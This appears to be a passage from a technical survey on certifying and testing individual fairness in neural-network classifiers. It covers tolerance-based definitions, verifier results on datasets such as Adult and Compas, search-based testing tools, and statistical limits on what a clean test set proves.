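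A verifier that works by regions can bound the unfair share of the domain without finding every member of U. The regions it proves unfair throughout give a lower bound, and everything it has not certified as fair gives an upper bound. For one Compas network, Kim and colleagues certified 97.27% of the domain and proved 2.72% unfair throughout, so the unfair share is between 2.72% and 2.73%. For the credit-risk network, which has more than 435 trillion possible individuals, they certified 58.44% and found 25,963 counterexamples but no region that was unfair throughout. The unfair share is therefore above zero and at most 41.56%.

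A share of zero means that the classifier is fair on the domain if the domain is finite and every x has a positive weight. Otherwise, the classifier may still be unfair at some inputs. For example, a measure based on past applicants gives no weight to combinations that none of them had. Real-valued features cause a similar problem even under a uniform measure. Suppose the score is |x₁ − 3| + s and interview scores can take any value from 1 to 5. Women with an interview score of exactly 3 get a score of 0 and are the only people who do not get the job. They occupy a line with no area, so the unfair share is 0%, although an employer might well give many people exactly 3. In a very large domain, even a tiny share can amount to many violations, since one in a million of 435 trillion is 435 million.

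Galhotra and colleagues prove that, over the full domain with every input counted equally, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions is at most the share of inputs in U, because only members of U can contribute to the difference. In the hiring network, 28 of the 30 women and 22 of the 30 men get the job. This difference of 20 percentage points equals the share of U because all six violations favour women. If three violations favoured women and three favoured men, the rates would be equal, but the share of U would still be 20%. The limit need not hold for real applicants, because women and men may differ in their interview scores and experience.

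## Allowing small differences in the other features

Under the exact definition, a woman with three years of experience and a man with three years and one month do not count as similar. A dataset with income, age and a dozen other features may contain no two people who differ only in gender, so one of the two people in an exact comparison is usually invented. Small differences can also act as proxies for gender. If men tend to round their experience up and women don't, a network that reacts to an extra month can favour one gender without using gender as an input.

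A tolerance deals with such cases by counting people as similar when their non-sensitive features are close. Biswas and Rajan give the example of two people whose ages differ by five years. If all similar people must get the same class, even a small tolerance on a feature means that the class can no longer depend on that feature on a continuous domain.

### Definitions with a tolerance

Let tᵢ be the tolerance for feature i. In Biswas and Rajan's relaxed definition, a network is fair on a domain if the domain contains no two inputs x and x′ such that

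- |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ tᵢ for every non-sensitive feature i,
- at least one sensitive feature differs, and
- the classes differ.

Setting every tᵢ to 0 gives the exact definition. A larger tolerance adds pairs and removes none, so a network that passes with a tolerance also passes the exact test, but one that passes the exact test may fail with a tolerance. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2023), which covers classifiers that label an input based on the most similar training records, applies the same condition to a single input. Anyone whose sensitive value differs from that person's, but whose other features are within the tolerance, must get the same class.

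Khedr and Shoukry instead call two inputs similar if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ tᵢ for every feature, including the sensitive ones. To let gender vary freely, the user sets its tolerance to its full range. (Their formula for the set of violating pairs has < in place of ≤. With a tolerance of 0, no pair could satisfy that, and every network would pass, so they presumably mean ≤.)

Under this wording, two similar people need not differ in a sensitive feature. Suppose the hiring network has a tolerance of one year for experience and none for the interview score. By Biswas and Rajan's definition, it then has 16 violating pairs instead of six. For example, the woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, who gets the job, now also forms a violating pair with the man who has the same score and four years of experience. Khedr and Shoukry's definition adds two pairs in which both people have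 the same gender. One is two women with an interview score of 1, of whom the one with three years of experience gets the job and the one with four doesn't. The other is two men with a score of 2, also with three and four years of experience.

Another family of definitions limits the gap between scores. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, start from a general condition with two thresholds, ε for people and δ for outcomes. If p(u) is the model's score for person u, the condition is that, for every two people u and v in the domain,

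if d(u, v) ≤ ε, then |p(u) − p(v)| ≤ δ.

John and colleagues use this for models that predict a number, with a separate threshold for each group of features. For classifiers, they require both people to get the same class. Benussi and colleagues apply the score version to neural networks, where p is the probability the network assigns to a class. They use a single distance d, which they can learn from data. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* gives the local version, where u is a fixed person and only v varies. The domain version holds exactly when the local version holds at every u with the same bound.

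The notation is easy to misread, because the same symbol can stand for a difference between people in one paper and a difference between outcomes in another.

| Source | Tolerance for people | What must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Rajan | εᵢ for each non-sensitive feature | Class |
| Khedr and Shoukry | δᵢ for each feature | Class |
| John and colleagues | εⱼ for each group of features | Class, or score to within δ |
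| Benussi and colleagues | ε on one distance | Score to within δ |
| *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* | δ on one distance | Score to within ε, at one input |

### Why equal classes leave only one class

Suppose each numerical feature can take any real value in its range and has a positive tolerance, while non-sensitive categorical features, such as occupation, must match exactly. A classifier that is fair over the whole domain then gives the same class to everyone with the same non-sensitive categorical features.

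To prove this, take any two such people, u and v, and suppose for the moment that their sensitive values are equal too. Choose a whole number N so large that |uᵢ − vᵢ|/N ≤ tᵢ for every numerical feature i. Then walk from u to v in N equal steps:

zₖ = u + (k/N)(v − u), for k = 0, 1, …, N.

Every zₖ lies in the domain, because a box contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each zₖ is similar to the next, so fairness gives them the same class. Therefore

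f(u) = f(z₁) = f(z₂) = … = f(v).

If the sensitive values of u and v differ, one further comparison changes them while everything else stays fixed.

Biswas and Rajan's definition compares only people with different sensitive values, but the proof needs little change. Each step from one woman to the next becomes two comparisons: the woman at zₖ with the man at zₖ, then that man with the woman at zₖ₊₁. The argument also works on any connected domain, because a chain of small steps within the domain can link any two of its points. If only some numerical features have a positive tolerance, the class cannot depend on those features but may still depend on the rest.

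For continuous features, the size of the tolerance doesn't change this conclusion. A chain across the full range of interview scores, from 1 to 5, takes 40 steps with a tolerance of 0.1 and 4,000 with a tolerance of 0.001, and the class can't change at any step in either case. The size does matter for whole-number features. If experience is recorded in whole years, a tolerance of half a year adds no pairs, but a tolerance of one year connects every value to every other through a chain.

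If an employer ignores gender and hires everybody with an interview score of at least 3, the rule is fair under the exact definition. With a tolerance of 0.1 it isn't fair on the domain, because a woman with a score of 3 gets the job and a man with 2.95 doesn't. Any other cutoff would fail in the same way, so the test can't distinguish a sexist rule from a gender-blind rule with a cutoff.

Fairness at a single input has no such consequence. With the same tolerance, the same rule is fair at every interview score below 2.9 and at every score of 3.1 or more. Only people with scores in the band between, which is 5% of the range, have a similar person on the other side of the cutoff. If no past applicant falls in that band, the test-set fairness rate is 100%.

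This happens because similarity is no longer transitive. When only gender may differ, anyone similar to a person's twin is also that person's twin, so a chain of similar people never leads to a different x. With a tolerance of 0.1, interview scores of 3.0 and 3.1 are similar, and so are 3.1 and 3.2, but 3.0 and 3.2 are not. Being in the same class is still transitive, so requiring it for every similar pair also requires it for people at opposite ends of a chain, even if they are not similar.

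The same problem arises in research on robustness, the study of whether small changes to an input can change its class. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, observe that no classifier can be robust at every point unless it is "entirely degenerate". Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, write that only networks that assign a single label to all inputs would meet this requirement. The proof above allows slightly more, since the label may differ between, say, occupations.

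The problem does not arise in the experiments of John and colleagues, who used the exact definition, letting the sensitive features vary without limit and giving all others a tolerance of 0. Biswas and Rajan also ran relaxed queries. One tested whether a network was fair with respect to race when people could also differ in marital status and still count as similar. With two such queries per dataset, they found violating pairs in 21 and 22 of their 25 networks and left the rest undecided. These results add little to the exact test, which had already found violations in 22 of the networks, because every exact violation is also a relaxed one.

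### The 2022 Adult experiment

Khedr and Shoukry compared fairness around the Adult training records with fairness on the whole domain at five tolerances. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so if weekly working hours range from 1 to 100, a tolerance of 0.02 is about two hours and a tolerance of 0.1 is about ten.

| Tolerance | Certified globally | Certified locally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.56% | 89.25% |
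| 0.03 | 65.98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 6.40% | 81.42% |
| 0.07 | 57.39% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 66.35% | 99.95% |

The local column comes from running the verifier around training records. For the global column, Khedr and Shoukry divided the domain into regions, one for each combination of categorical values, and counted the regions without a violating pair.

The paper's text gives 100% local fairness for rows 1 to 4, but in the table only the rows for 0.03 and 0.07 have it. The AAAI 2023 version names rows 2 and 4 instead, which fits the table above. But that version's own table leaves out the tolerance of 0.02, so its two 100% results are the first and third entries.

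The rows also can't all describe the same network. A larger tolerance only adds pairs, so one network's global percentage could never rise from 6.56% to 65.98%. According to the conference version, Khedr and Shoukry trained several networks with a method that penalises unfairness around the training records. Readers can compare the two columns within a row, but the table doesn't show how increasing the tolerance affects a single network.

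The collapse suggests another reading of the global column, though this is an inference that Khedr and Shoukry do not make. Each region fixes the categorical features and apparently lets the numerical ones vary over their full ranges, with the same positive tolerance for each. If the verifier treats the numerical features as real numbers, the proof applies to each region separately, so a region passes exactly when the network gives everybody in it the same class. The figure of 57.39% would then be the share of categorical combinations for which the network's decision never depends on age, working hours or any other numerical feature.

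One of their later results is compatible with this. A network they trained for fairness on the whole domain, with a tolerance, passed in 100% of the Adult regions. Its test accuracy was 82.34%, against 84.55% for an ordinary network. It predicted a high income for 17.4% of people, so it was not constant overall, but it could have been constant within each region if it relied only on features such as occupation and marital status. The results call for some caution, because the ordinary network passed in 6.40% of regions with a tolerance but only 1.77% with exact equality. That is impossible if both tests used the same regions and sensitive feature, so some detail of the set-up must differ between them.

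If the inference is right, the experiment provides little evidence of hidden discrimination. A region could fail because the network predicts a high income for people who work 60 hours a week and a low one for people who work 20, even if gender and race have no effect on its predictions.

### Pairs that straddle two regions

Dividing a domain into regions is safe under the exact definition because both members of a violating pair have the same x. With a tolerance, however, one member can lie just inside a region and the other just outside it.

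For example, suppose a verifier checks the rule that hires at an interview score of 3 or more, and splits the domain at exactly 3. Everybody in the lower region gets "refuse" and everybody in the upper one gets "hire", so the verifier certifies both regions. The woman with a score of 3 and the man with 2.95 are in different regions, so the verifier never compares them. In effect, it has checked a different definition, in which people count as similar only if they are also in the same region.

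One remedy is to split the domain only along features that similar people must share. Biswas and Rajan's program doesn't split the range of any feature that has a tolerance. Khedr and Shoukry split along categorical features, which must match exactly in their Adult experiment. Another remedy is to let the regions overlap. If the verifier searches for one member of the pair in a region and for the other in the same region enlarged by the tolerance on every side, it can't miss a pair.

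Athavale and colleagues raise a related objection to splitting by category. Such a method doesn't compare two inputs that differ in a categorical feature, even if they get different classes. Skipping the comparison is correct if the fairness definition never counts different occupations as similar. But if it treats "sales" and "marketing" as interchangeable, as an employer might, a verifier that puts them in separate regions will miss violating pairs.

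### Limiting the gap between scores

The collapse occurs because similar people must get equal scores. If their scores may differ slightly, the differences can add up along a chain of similar people. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.08. Getting from a score of 0.1 to 0.9 then takes at least ten steps, because nine steps can change the score by only 0.72. If each step allows a difference of up to half a year of experience, and only gender may differ besides, two applicants with these scores must be more than four and a half years apart in experience. The network can still separate strong applicants from weak ones, but its scores must change gradually.

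The limit also means that, with a threshold of 0.5, everyone similar to a person who scores 0.58 or more gets the positive class, since none of them can score below 0.5. Likewise, everyone similar to a person who scores below 0.42 gets the negative class. Violating pairs can therefore occur only among people who score between 0.42 and 0.58.

Within that band, similar people can get opposite decisions even when the score guarantee holds. A fixed threshold causes this problem, which Dwork and colleagues avoided by randomising the decision.

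A strict limit on the score gap between similar people can still restrict how much scores differ between very different people. Suppose every numerical feature runs from 0 to 1 and has a tolerance of 0.1. Any two people with the same categorical features are then at most ten steps apart, where each step changes every numerical feature by at most 0.1. If each step can change the score by at most 0.05, their scores can differ by at most 0.5.

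Ordinary networks are often far from such limits. In the hiring network, the raw score changes by at most 0.6 when only gender changes, but by up to 0.76 when experience may also differ by a year. Benussi and colleagues examined networks with one to four layers, trained without the sensitive features. At a tolerance of 0.25, their upper bound on the gap between two similar people's outputs was above 0.5 for each model, enough to put the two people in different classes at the usual threshold. The real gaps may be smaller.

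### Protecting only confident decisions

Athavale and colleagues keep the requirement of equal classes but apply it only when the network is confident. They define confidence as the largest of the class probabilities that the softmax function produces. For a confidence threshold κ, a network is fair if

x and x′ are similar, and conf(x) > κ, imply f(x) = f(x′).

The requirement applies when at least one of the two people gets a confident decision. A chain of similar people can now lead from "hire" to "refuse" if it passes through a zone of low confidence wide enough that nobody with a confident decision is similar to someone with the opposite decision.

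The experiments used four networks with up to 50 neurons. Accuracy was 71% on German Credit, 74% on Compas, 94% on Law School and 77% on Adult. The paper reports fairness results for two of the networks.

| Network | Sensitive feature | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Certified | 10 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | Certified | 11 seconds |
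| Compas | Gender | 0.5 | Violating pair | 7 seconds |
| Compas | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Violating pair | 18 seconds |
| Compas | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Violating pair | 26 seconds |
| Compas | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Certified | 171 minutes |

The method only approximates the Compas network's confidence because the network has three classes. When Athavale and colleagues ran the network on the violating pair for ethnicity, its true confidence was 0.969. For ethnicity, the network is therefore fair above a confidence of 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, while its fairness between those values is undecided. For gender, they found violating pairs at every threshold they tried.

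They also tested robustness, where small changes in any feature must not alter a confident decision. The German Credit network had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and passed above 0.75. The other three passed "for confidence values above 0.5". But with two classes, the confidence is always above 0.5 except at an exact tie, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes almost nobody and the collapse occurs again. If the tests included 0.5 itself and let numerical features vary, the Adult and Law School networks must give one class to everyone with the same categorical features. This is again an inference, but it is consistent with the Adult network's accuracy of 77%, which is barely above the three quarters it would get by always predicting a low income.

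A user can also search for the lowest threshold at which the proof succeeds. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) defines its problem as computing this minimum. It also defines a targeted version that forbids only changes into one named class. For Compas, this could rule out any change to "high risk" between similar defendants but allow changes between "low" and "medium".

This approach relies on the network's own measure of confidence, which may mean little. If the hiring network's score passes through a sigmoid, the most confident decision in any of its six exact violating pairs has a confidence of about 0.637. With a threshold of 0.64 and no tolerance, the network would count as fair, although gender decides the outcome in a fifth of all pairs. Multiplying its output weights by ten would leave every classification unchanged but raise that confidence to 0.996, and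 the network would fail. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network that is never confident passes automatically, and they refer to research on calibration, which tries to make confidence match accuracy.

The requirement also leaves out applicants close to the cutoff, for whom fairness may matter most because a small effect of gender can decide their applications.

### Refusing to decide near the cutoff

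Leino and colleagues add an extra output, ⊥, to indicate that the classifier abstains. Two inputs within a distance ε of each other must get the same class unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. The classifier can still assign different classes to different regions, as long as a margin of abstentions at least ε wide separates them.

The construction uses a bound Kᵢ on how fast the score yᵢ for class i can change per unit of distance. The network outputs the highest-scoring class j only if yⱼ exceeds every other score yᵢ by more than (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r, and otherwise abstains. When it outputs j, changing the input by r or less can't give another class the highest score. Setting r to ε/2 is enough for the whole domain. If two people are at most ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. Any class the network outputs for either person must then be the highest-scoring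 class at that point, so if it outputs a class for both, they get the same one.

If the employer with a cutoff of 3 abstained on scores from 2.9 to 3.1, at least 0.2 points would separate anyone it hired from anyone it rejected. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) notes that this works for any classifier, by keeping its decisions wherever they are provably stable and abstaining everywhere else.

Leino and colleagues tested their method on images rather than decisions about people. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network classified 63% of the images correctly with a proof of robustness at a radius of 1.58. A network that always abstains would also meet the definition, so how often a network abstains matters as much as the proof.

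In hiring, an abstention would probably send the application to a human. The guarantee counts "hire" and ⊥ as compatible, so a network could output "hire" for women and ⊥ for every otherwise identical man without violating it. An employer could prevent this by combining two requirements. People who differ only in gender must get exactly the same output, including ⊥, while people who also differ slightly in other features may get different outputs only if one of the outputs is ⊥. The rule that abstains between 2.9 and 3.1 for both women and men satisfies both requirements.

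## Checking sampled inputs and what a clean result leaves open

Anyone who can run a classifier can check whether it is fair in the exact sense at a given input, even without its weights or training data. Repeating the check for every record in a test set gives the test-set fairness rate.

### Running the check

The procedure has four steps.

1. List every combination of sensitive values. Gender alone gives two combinations, and gender with five races gives ten.
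2. For each test record, hold x fixed and run the network once for each combination on the list.
3. Compare the classes. If they all agree, the network is fair at this record. Otherwise, save a violating pair with its two scores.
4. Report the fairness rate, the number of records, the list of combinations and the violating pairs.

Suppose the test set for the hiring network contains five applicants, whose interview scores and years of experience are (1, 3), (2, 1), (2, 5), (3, 2) and (5, 5). Changing gender changes the class for the applicants with (1, 3) and (2, 5). The other three keep their class, so the rate is 60%.

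The violating pairs are worth reporting along with the rate because they show where the problem is. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer who says it is much easier to get colleagues to accept and solve a problem when there are "a hundred examples" of it.

With n test records and k combinations of sensitive values, the check takes n × k runs. Zhang and Sun use 6,512 test records from Adult, so checking gender takes 13,024 runs. With the 90 combinations in Akash and colleagues' Adult network, the same records would need 586,080 runs, which is still a modest amount of computing for a network of this size. But the number of runs grows quickly as sensitive features are added, because k is the product of the number of values each feature can take.

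### Mistakes that change the result

A common mistake is to break a one-hot code. Suppose the software stores gender in two columns, with 1 0 for a woman and 0 1 for a man. A script that changes only the first column turns the woman's code into 0 0, which matches neither gender. The network still returns a class, so the tester may record a violation that no applicant could experience, or miss one that affects real applicants. It is safer to change the original record and then run it through the same preparation code as any other application, which also updates any columns calculated from gender.

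Another mistake is to change only one sensitive feature. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, note that testers often consider one sensitive feature at a time even when the dataset has several. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* is ambiguous about which it does. Its text measures the computation for the check by the number of all combinations of sensitive values, but its printed algorithm replaces one value at a time. Testing one feature at a time and testing all combinations give the same result over a full domain, but on a test set a network can pass every one-at-a-time test and still fail the joint one.

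Testers also sometimes reduce age to two groups. If a lender's network refuses everybody over 60, comparing each applicant at ages 30 and 50 will miss this. The check should cover every age in the range when the network takes age in years. If the network receives only "young" or "old", two runs per applicant are enough, but the result doesn't apply to a system that uses exact ages.

A shortcut is to change the sensitive value once, at random. Suppose a network treats four races alike and the fifth differently. For an applicant of one of the four, a random change to another race has only a one-in-four chance of revealing the violation. Huang and colleagues calculate a sampled bias rate this way. The rate was 0% for four Bank Marketing networks, yet their search tool found a violating pair in each. Some of these zeros may have occurred because the random changes missed the relevant ages.

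### Rates on six public datasets

Zhang and Sun held out 20% of each dataset and ran the check on networks trained with several methods. Ordinary training only minimises prediction error. LCIFR learns an internal representation in which similar people are close together, then tries to certify fairness around individual inputs. MILP, from Benussi and colleagues, limits how much the score can change between similar people. U-DIF, from *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, limits the average score gap in populations close to the data.

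| Dataset (sensitive feature) | Test records (approx.) | Ordinary | LCIFR | MILP | U-DIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (age) | 6,512 | 96.80% | 100% | 92.83% | 100% |
| Adult (race) | 6,512 | 96.64% | 100% | 99.22% | 100% |
| Adult (gender) | 6,512 | 96.36% | 100% | 94.68% | 99.72% |
| Bank Marketing (age) | 9,000 | 84.19% | 99.94% | 96.93% | 100% |
| German Credit (age) | 200 | 88.50% | 100% | 83.50% | 100% |
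| German Credit (gender) | 200 | 87.00% | 100% | 90.00% | 100% |
| Compas (race) | 1,234 | 90.11% | 100% | 95.71% | 100% |
| Health (gender) | 43,683 | 64.10% | 99.10% | 96.61% | 100% |
| Law School (gender) | 4,482 | 25.60% | 51.10% | 98.62% | 90.36% |

With ordinary training, changing the gender input changed the predicted class for about 237 people in the Adult test set, 15,700 in Health and 3,300 in Law School. Training with LCIFR eliminated every such violation in the Adult test set, but the decision still depended on gender for 2,191 people in Law School. Training for local guarantees evidently does not secure one for every test input.

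Even a rate close to 100% can leave many people affected. LCIFR's 99.10% on Health means that 393 people still had a decision that depended on gender. U-DIF's 90.36% on Law School corresponds to about 432 people. (Zhang and Sun print 423, apparently with two digits swapped.)

MILP limits score gaps but does not require equal classes, and it did worse than ordinary training in three rows. One of these differences, five points for age in German Credit, amounts to only ten people out of 200.

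The Law School result for ordinary training is surprising because gender affected three quarters of the network's decisions without making them noticeably more accurate. The network's accuracy was 84.41%, against 84.40% for Zhang and Sun's method, which reached 100% in every row. A network can learn to depend on a feature it doesn't need, but a broken gender code in the check could also produce a very low rate, so it would help to see some of the violating pairs.

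### What a clean test set proves

Suppose a check finds no violations at all. Let p be the share of the population at whose inputs the classifier is unfair. If the test set consists of n independent draws from that population, the chance that it contains no unfair input is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If p were larger than this, fewer than 5% of such test sets would be clean. A clean result therefore puts p below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

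For the 6,512 Adult records, the limit is about 0.046%, so up to 460 in a million people from the same population could still get a decision that depends on a sensitive feature. For the 200 German Credit records, the limit is 1.5%, or 15,000 people in a million. Doubling the test set halves the limit, but no finite number of random draws brings it to zero.

The limit applies to the population as a whole and may be much weaker for a small group within it. If a group makes up 1% of the population, about 65 of the 6,512 records belong to it. Even if all 65 are clean, up to 4.6% of the group's inputs could still be unfair. For a group with no records in the test set, the result gives no limit.

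The calculation also depends on how the tester obtained the records:

- The test records must come from the population that will use the system. The Census Income data behind Adult date from the 1990s, so a clean result on them says little about applicants to a bank today.
- The tester must not have used the same records to train, choose or repair the network. If a developer removes every violation in a test set and then runs the same test again, the clean result gives no limit for new people.
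- The draws must be independent. A thousand copies of one record provide no more information than one.

A network can show no violations in a large sample of inputs and still be unfair on its domain. Huang and colleagues measured a sampled bias rate of 0% for sex on GC4, a German Credit network. They then used a solver to look for violations at 1,500 inputs and found none. Biswas and Rajan had divided the same network's domain into 201 regions and found violating pairs in two of them. The results are compatible because a sample may miss violations that occur only in a small part of the domain.

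A clean dataset does not guarantee a fair network either, as Urban and colleagues' German Credit experiment showed. In *DeepGemini*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 60 networks on versions of German Credit and Compas that had a dataset fairness score of 100%. They searched for violations in only one part of each domain, people with a house in German Credit and women under 25 in Compas, and found violating pairs in 17 of the 60 networks.

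### Searching beyond the data

A test-set check tries new sensitive values but keeps the values of x that appear in the data. Search-based testing tries new values of x as well. Themis, a tool by Galhotra and colleagues, draws these values at random from the features' ranges. This works well when violations are common. In the hiring network, where 20% of inputs are unfair, 14 random draws have a 96% chance of including at least one unfair input. If only one input in a million were unfair, finding one would take a million draws on average.

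Later tools therefore guide the search. Aequitas starts with random inputs and, when it finds a violation, searches nearby by making small changes to the non-sensitive features. It learns which features are worth changing, but it favors the same features everywhere in the domain. SG approximates the network near an input with a decision tree, then uses a solver to find inputs that take other branches of the tree.

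ADF, the tool presented in *Automatic Fairness Testing*, uses the network's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature. The hiring network illustrates ADF's global phase, which looks for a first violation. For an applicant with an interview score of 3 and three years of experience, the network outputs 1.32 if the applicant is a woman and 0.72 if he is a man, so both get the job. For both, an extra interview point raises the output by 0.6 and an extra year of experience lowers it by 0.16.

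ADF selects the non-sensitive features whose gradients have the same sign for both people. It moves each of these features by one unit in the direction that increases the training error. If the correct label is "hire", ADF lowers the interview score and raises the experience, so the next input is (2, 4). There the woman gets 0.56 and the man gets −0.04, so ADF has found a violating pair in one step. If the classes still agreed, it would repeat the process, up to a set number of times.

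The local phase searches near the first violation for more. ADF is now more likely to pick features with small gradients, because changing them is less likely to put both people in the same class. At (2, 4), it would pick experience with a probability of about 79% and the interview score with 21%, then move the chosen feature up or down at random. With five years of experience the pair still violates fairness, but with three years both people get the job.

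In an experiment on the Adult dataset, ADF found 47,644 inputs at which changing gender changed the class, and Aequitas found 2,930. Across six combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, 40.89% of the distinct inputs that ADF tried were unfair, compared with 18.22% of those that Aequitas tried.

These numbers measure the search, not the share of people who would face discrimination. ADF moves towards inputs where violations are likely, then searches around the violations it finds. With 1,000 starting records on Adult, its global phase found 334 violations for gender, and its local phase searched around each one, with up to 1,000 attempts. Much of the total of 47,644 therefore reflects how long ADF searched the same neighbourhoods. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) adds that such searches typically report that violations exist but do not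 quantify disparities between groups.

A recent tool, Du and Chen's CausalFT, uses the training data to estimate which non-sensitive feature the sensitive one influences most, as age might influence marital status. It then uses that estimate to guide an existing search tool. CausalFT improved the search in 1,209 (93%) of 1,296 combinations of dataset, sensitive feature, model, search tool and fairness measure, and added at most about 270 seconds of running time.

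However, CausalFT also relaxes the definition of a violation by letting the two people differ in both the sensitive feature and the related one. A network that ignores age but uses marital status could therefore fail the test. This may help developers find proxies, but not all such pairs violate the exact definition.

Huang and colleagues use a solver instead. Their tool PyCT follows an input through the network and records which neurons switch on. The solver then looks for another sensitive value that would switch on a different set, since the class may change there. PyCT found violating pairs in 23 of 25 benchmark networks. For five of these, Biswas and Rajan's verifier had reported no violation. Only on GC4 did the verifier succeed where PyCT did not.

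A single valid violating pair shows that a network is not fair on a domain. If a guided search finds none, the 3/n limit on the violation rate doesn't apply, because the search doesn't draw its inputs independently from a population. It may have looked in the wrong places or stopped too early. To certify a network, a search must provably cover every possibility, as a verifier does.

Retraining a network on the violations that a search finds doesn't guarantee that none remain. Huang and colleagues tested a network trained on the Adult dataset before and after such retraining. Its sampled bias rate fell from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, depending on the method, but they still found a violating pair in each of the three retrained networks.

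### Which inputs should count

A claim that a classifier is fair on a domain covers every possible applicant, including people missing from the data. Some may be missing because of past discrimination. If an employer discouraged older women from applying, its records will contain few of them, so a sample from those records will provide little evidence about a group with particular reason to worry about unfair treatment. A proof for the whole domain covers these women without assuming how common they are, and it remains valid if different people start to apply.

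The objection to checking fairness over a whole box of feature ranges is that the box contains many combinations that no person has. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* gives the example of a "three-year-old billionaire" who applies for a small business loan. Requiring fair treatment of such applicants constrains the network and makes verification harder without helping anybody.

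Impossible combinations can make up most of a domain. In the original Adult data, for example, the two education columns have 16 values each. A box allows all 256 combinations, but only 16 of them are consistent, so about 94% of the box describes people with contradictory education records.

This affects any score that measures the share of a box where a network is fair. Xie and colleagues suggest that a bank could require a network to be fair on more than 95% of its input space. If only 6.25% of the combinations in a box are possible, a network that is unfair at 5% of the inputs in the box would only just miss that target. But if all of those unfair inputs were possible, the network would be unfair at 80% of the inputs that a real person could have.

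Search tools can produce unrealistic inputs too. In a worked example for ADF, one Adult record has the code 100 for native country, which means the value is missing. ADF lowers the code to 99 and then replaces it with 39, the highest valid country code. The result is within the permitted range, but the record now lists a native country that has no basis in the original data. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that tools with full access to a model often fail to generate natural examples, and *Latent Imitator* (2023) presents a tool designed to produce them.

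Changing a sensitive feature alone can create an unrealistic record, such as a female husband in the Adult dataset. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists such tests, and the false positives they cause, among the difficulties of fairness testing. This problem affects checks on a test set as well as searches, because the changed record is usually not in the data.

Impossible inputs don't invalidate a successful proof, because a proof for the whole box also covers every real person in it. They matter when the verifier finds a violation or runs out of time. If the violating pair is impossible, the developer can add a constraint that excludes it and run the verifier again. A minimum age of 18 removes the three-year-old, and a rule that the two education columns must match removes the contradictory records.

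Such rules are easier to defend than leaving people out just because they are missing from the data. A regulator can read a minimum age and object to it, but may not notice that a sample contains no women over 60. The rules should exclude only people who could not exist, though, and not rare ones such as adult billionaires, who can still apply for loans.

In practice, nobody can list every impossible combination of a dozen features, so some violations will remain hard to judge, and a claim about the domain will still cover some people who cannot exist. That seems tolerable when a verifier can finish the proof. Otherwise, a developer may want a guarantee that covers more than the test set but less than the whole domain.

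### Certificates for populations near the data

*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* offers a guarantee of this kind. Let I(x) be the largest gap between the score of a person x, here including the sensitive features, and the score of anyone similar to x. A local certificate limits I(x) for one person. The distributional certificate limits its average over a population, and it must hold for every population P close to the observed one, P₀:

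average of I(x) over P ≤ ε, whenever W(P, P₀) ≤ γ.

W is the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, it is the smallest average distance people's features must move to turn one population into the other. With γ = 0.1, everybody could move by 0.1, or one person in ten could move by 1 and the rest not at all. A very unusual person, such as a three-year-old billionaire, can still appear in such a population but can make up only a small part of it, so the method avoids giving that person the same importance as an ordinary applicant.

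The method calculates the certificate by finding an upper limit on I(x) around each observed person and then looking for the worst way to allocate the permitted movement. The experiments used census data from the Folktables collection, with gender as the sensitive feature and 1,000 test records. The table compares networks trained without the gender column to networks trained with U-DIF. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a certified limit of 1 provides no information.

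| Task | Accuracy without gender column | Certified limit | Accuracy with U-DIF | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 82.0% | 1.000 | 72.5% | 0.042 |
| Employment | 80.9% | 0.999 | 72.4% | 0.067 |
| Health insurance | 72.1% | 1.000 | 68.1% | 0.071 |

The networks with stronger guarantees were between 4 and 9.5 percentage points less accurate. The method overestimates the gaps, more so for networks not trained for certification, so the limits near 1 do not show that the other networks were extremely unfair.

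The guarantee has an additional margin of error because 1,000 records are only a sample of the population. According to the paper, the estimate is within τ of the true value with probability 1 − λ if the number of records is at least

ln(2/λ) / (2τ²).

With 1,000 records and 95% confidence, τ is about 0.043. For the income task, the limit for the real population is therefore about 0.085, roughly twice the figure in the table.

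An average can also hide serious violations. A limit of 0.042 would allow 4.2% of people to have a gap of 1 while everybody else had none. Like other limits on score gaps, the certificate doesn't guarantee equal classes. In Zhang and Sun's test, U-DIF still left 18 people in Adult with a class that depended on gender.

The user must also choose γ, which requires some idea of how much the population might change. In one experiment, a network trained on data from California had to remain fair in other US states. Measured distances between the states suggested γ values of up to 0.15 for the employment task and 0.4 for health insurance. A developer without data from the new population has to estimate γ from knowledge of the field. If the population changes by more than γ, the certificate no longer applies.

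## Why the whole domain is the harder target

Proving that a network is fair on the whole domain is much harder than getting a clean test result. Part of the difficulty comes from the size of the domain, which is not determined by the size of the network.

### More people than anyone can list

The credit-risk network has only nine hidden neurons, but its input domain contains more than 435 trillion possible individuals. A computer that ran the network a million times a second would need almost 14 years to run it on all of them. At a billion runs a second it would need five days, which is barely feasible. But every additional feature multiplies the total, so one more feature with 100 values would raise the time from five days to about 500.

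Real-valued features make listing impossible, since there are infinitely many interview scores between 1 and 2.

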